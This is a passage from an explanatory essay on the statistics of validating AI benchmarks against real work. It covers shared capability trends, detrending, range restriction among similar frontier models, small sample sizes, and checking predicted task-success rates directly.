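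The raw correlation also barely distinguishes a good benchmark from a bad one. With the same yearly averages, it would have been 1.00 if the higher scorer had been better at real work in all four years, and still 0.90 if the higher scorer had been worse in all four.

Real benchmarks share trends like this. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all began rising faster after 2023, apparently because developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Subtracting a straight line from each measure would still leave them correlated, because all three bend upwards at about the same time. Comparing models of the same age avoids this problem.

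Whether to remove the trend depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to replace last year's model can reasonably use the raw relationship, since the new model is probably better at most things. The trend is misleading for anyone choosing between current models or asking whether skill at bounded tasks also brings skill at open-ended research.

Removing the trend restricts the range of scores, a problem that researchers who study hiring would recognise, because leading models released at about the same time score similarly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists three leading models with scores of 162, 164 and 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model depends on the work, since GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. With differences this small, even a valid benchmark could easily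 rank models in the wrong order.

There are also too few models to test for a correlation reliably. With six models of the same age, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. A study would need about 70 candidates to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33. Researchers could recruit that many mechanics, but developers release far fewer leading AI models in a year. Running each model many times would reduce the noise in its scores but wouldn't increase the number of candidates.

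Evaluators could learn more by checking predictions about each agent. If an agent's benchmark results imply that it will complete 56% of eight-hour tasks, an evaluator could give it a hundred real tasks of that length and count how many results an employer accepts. This check needs only one model. It also works better for AI than for people, because an evaluator can run copies of an agent on the test and on the job in the same week, whereas an employer has to hire someone and wait to see how they perform.
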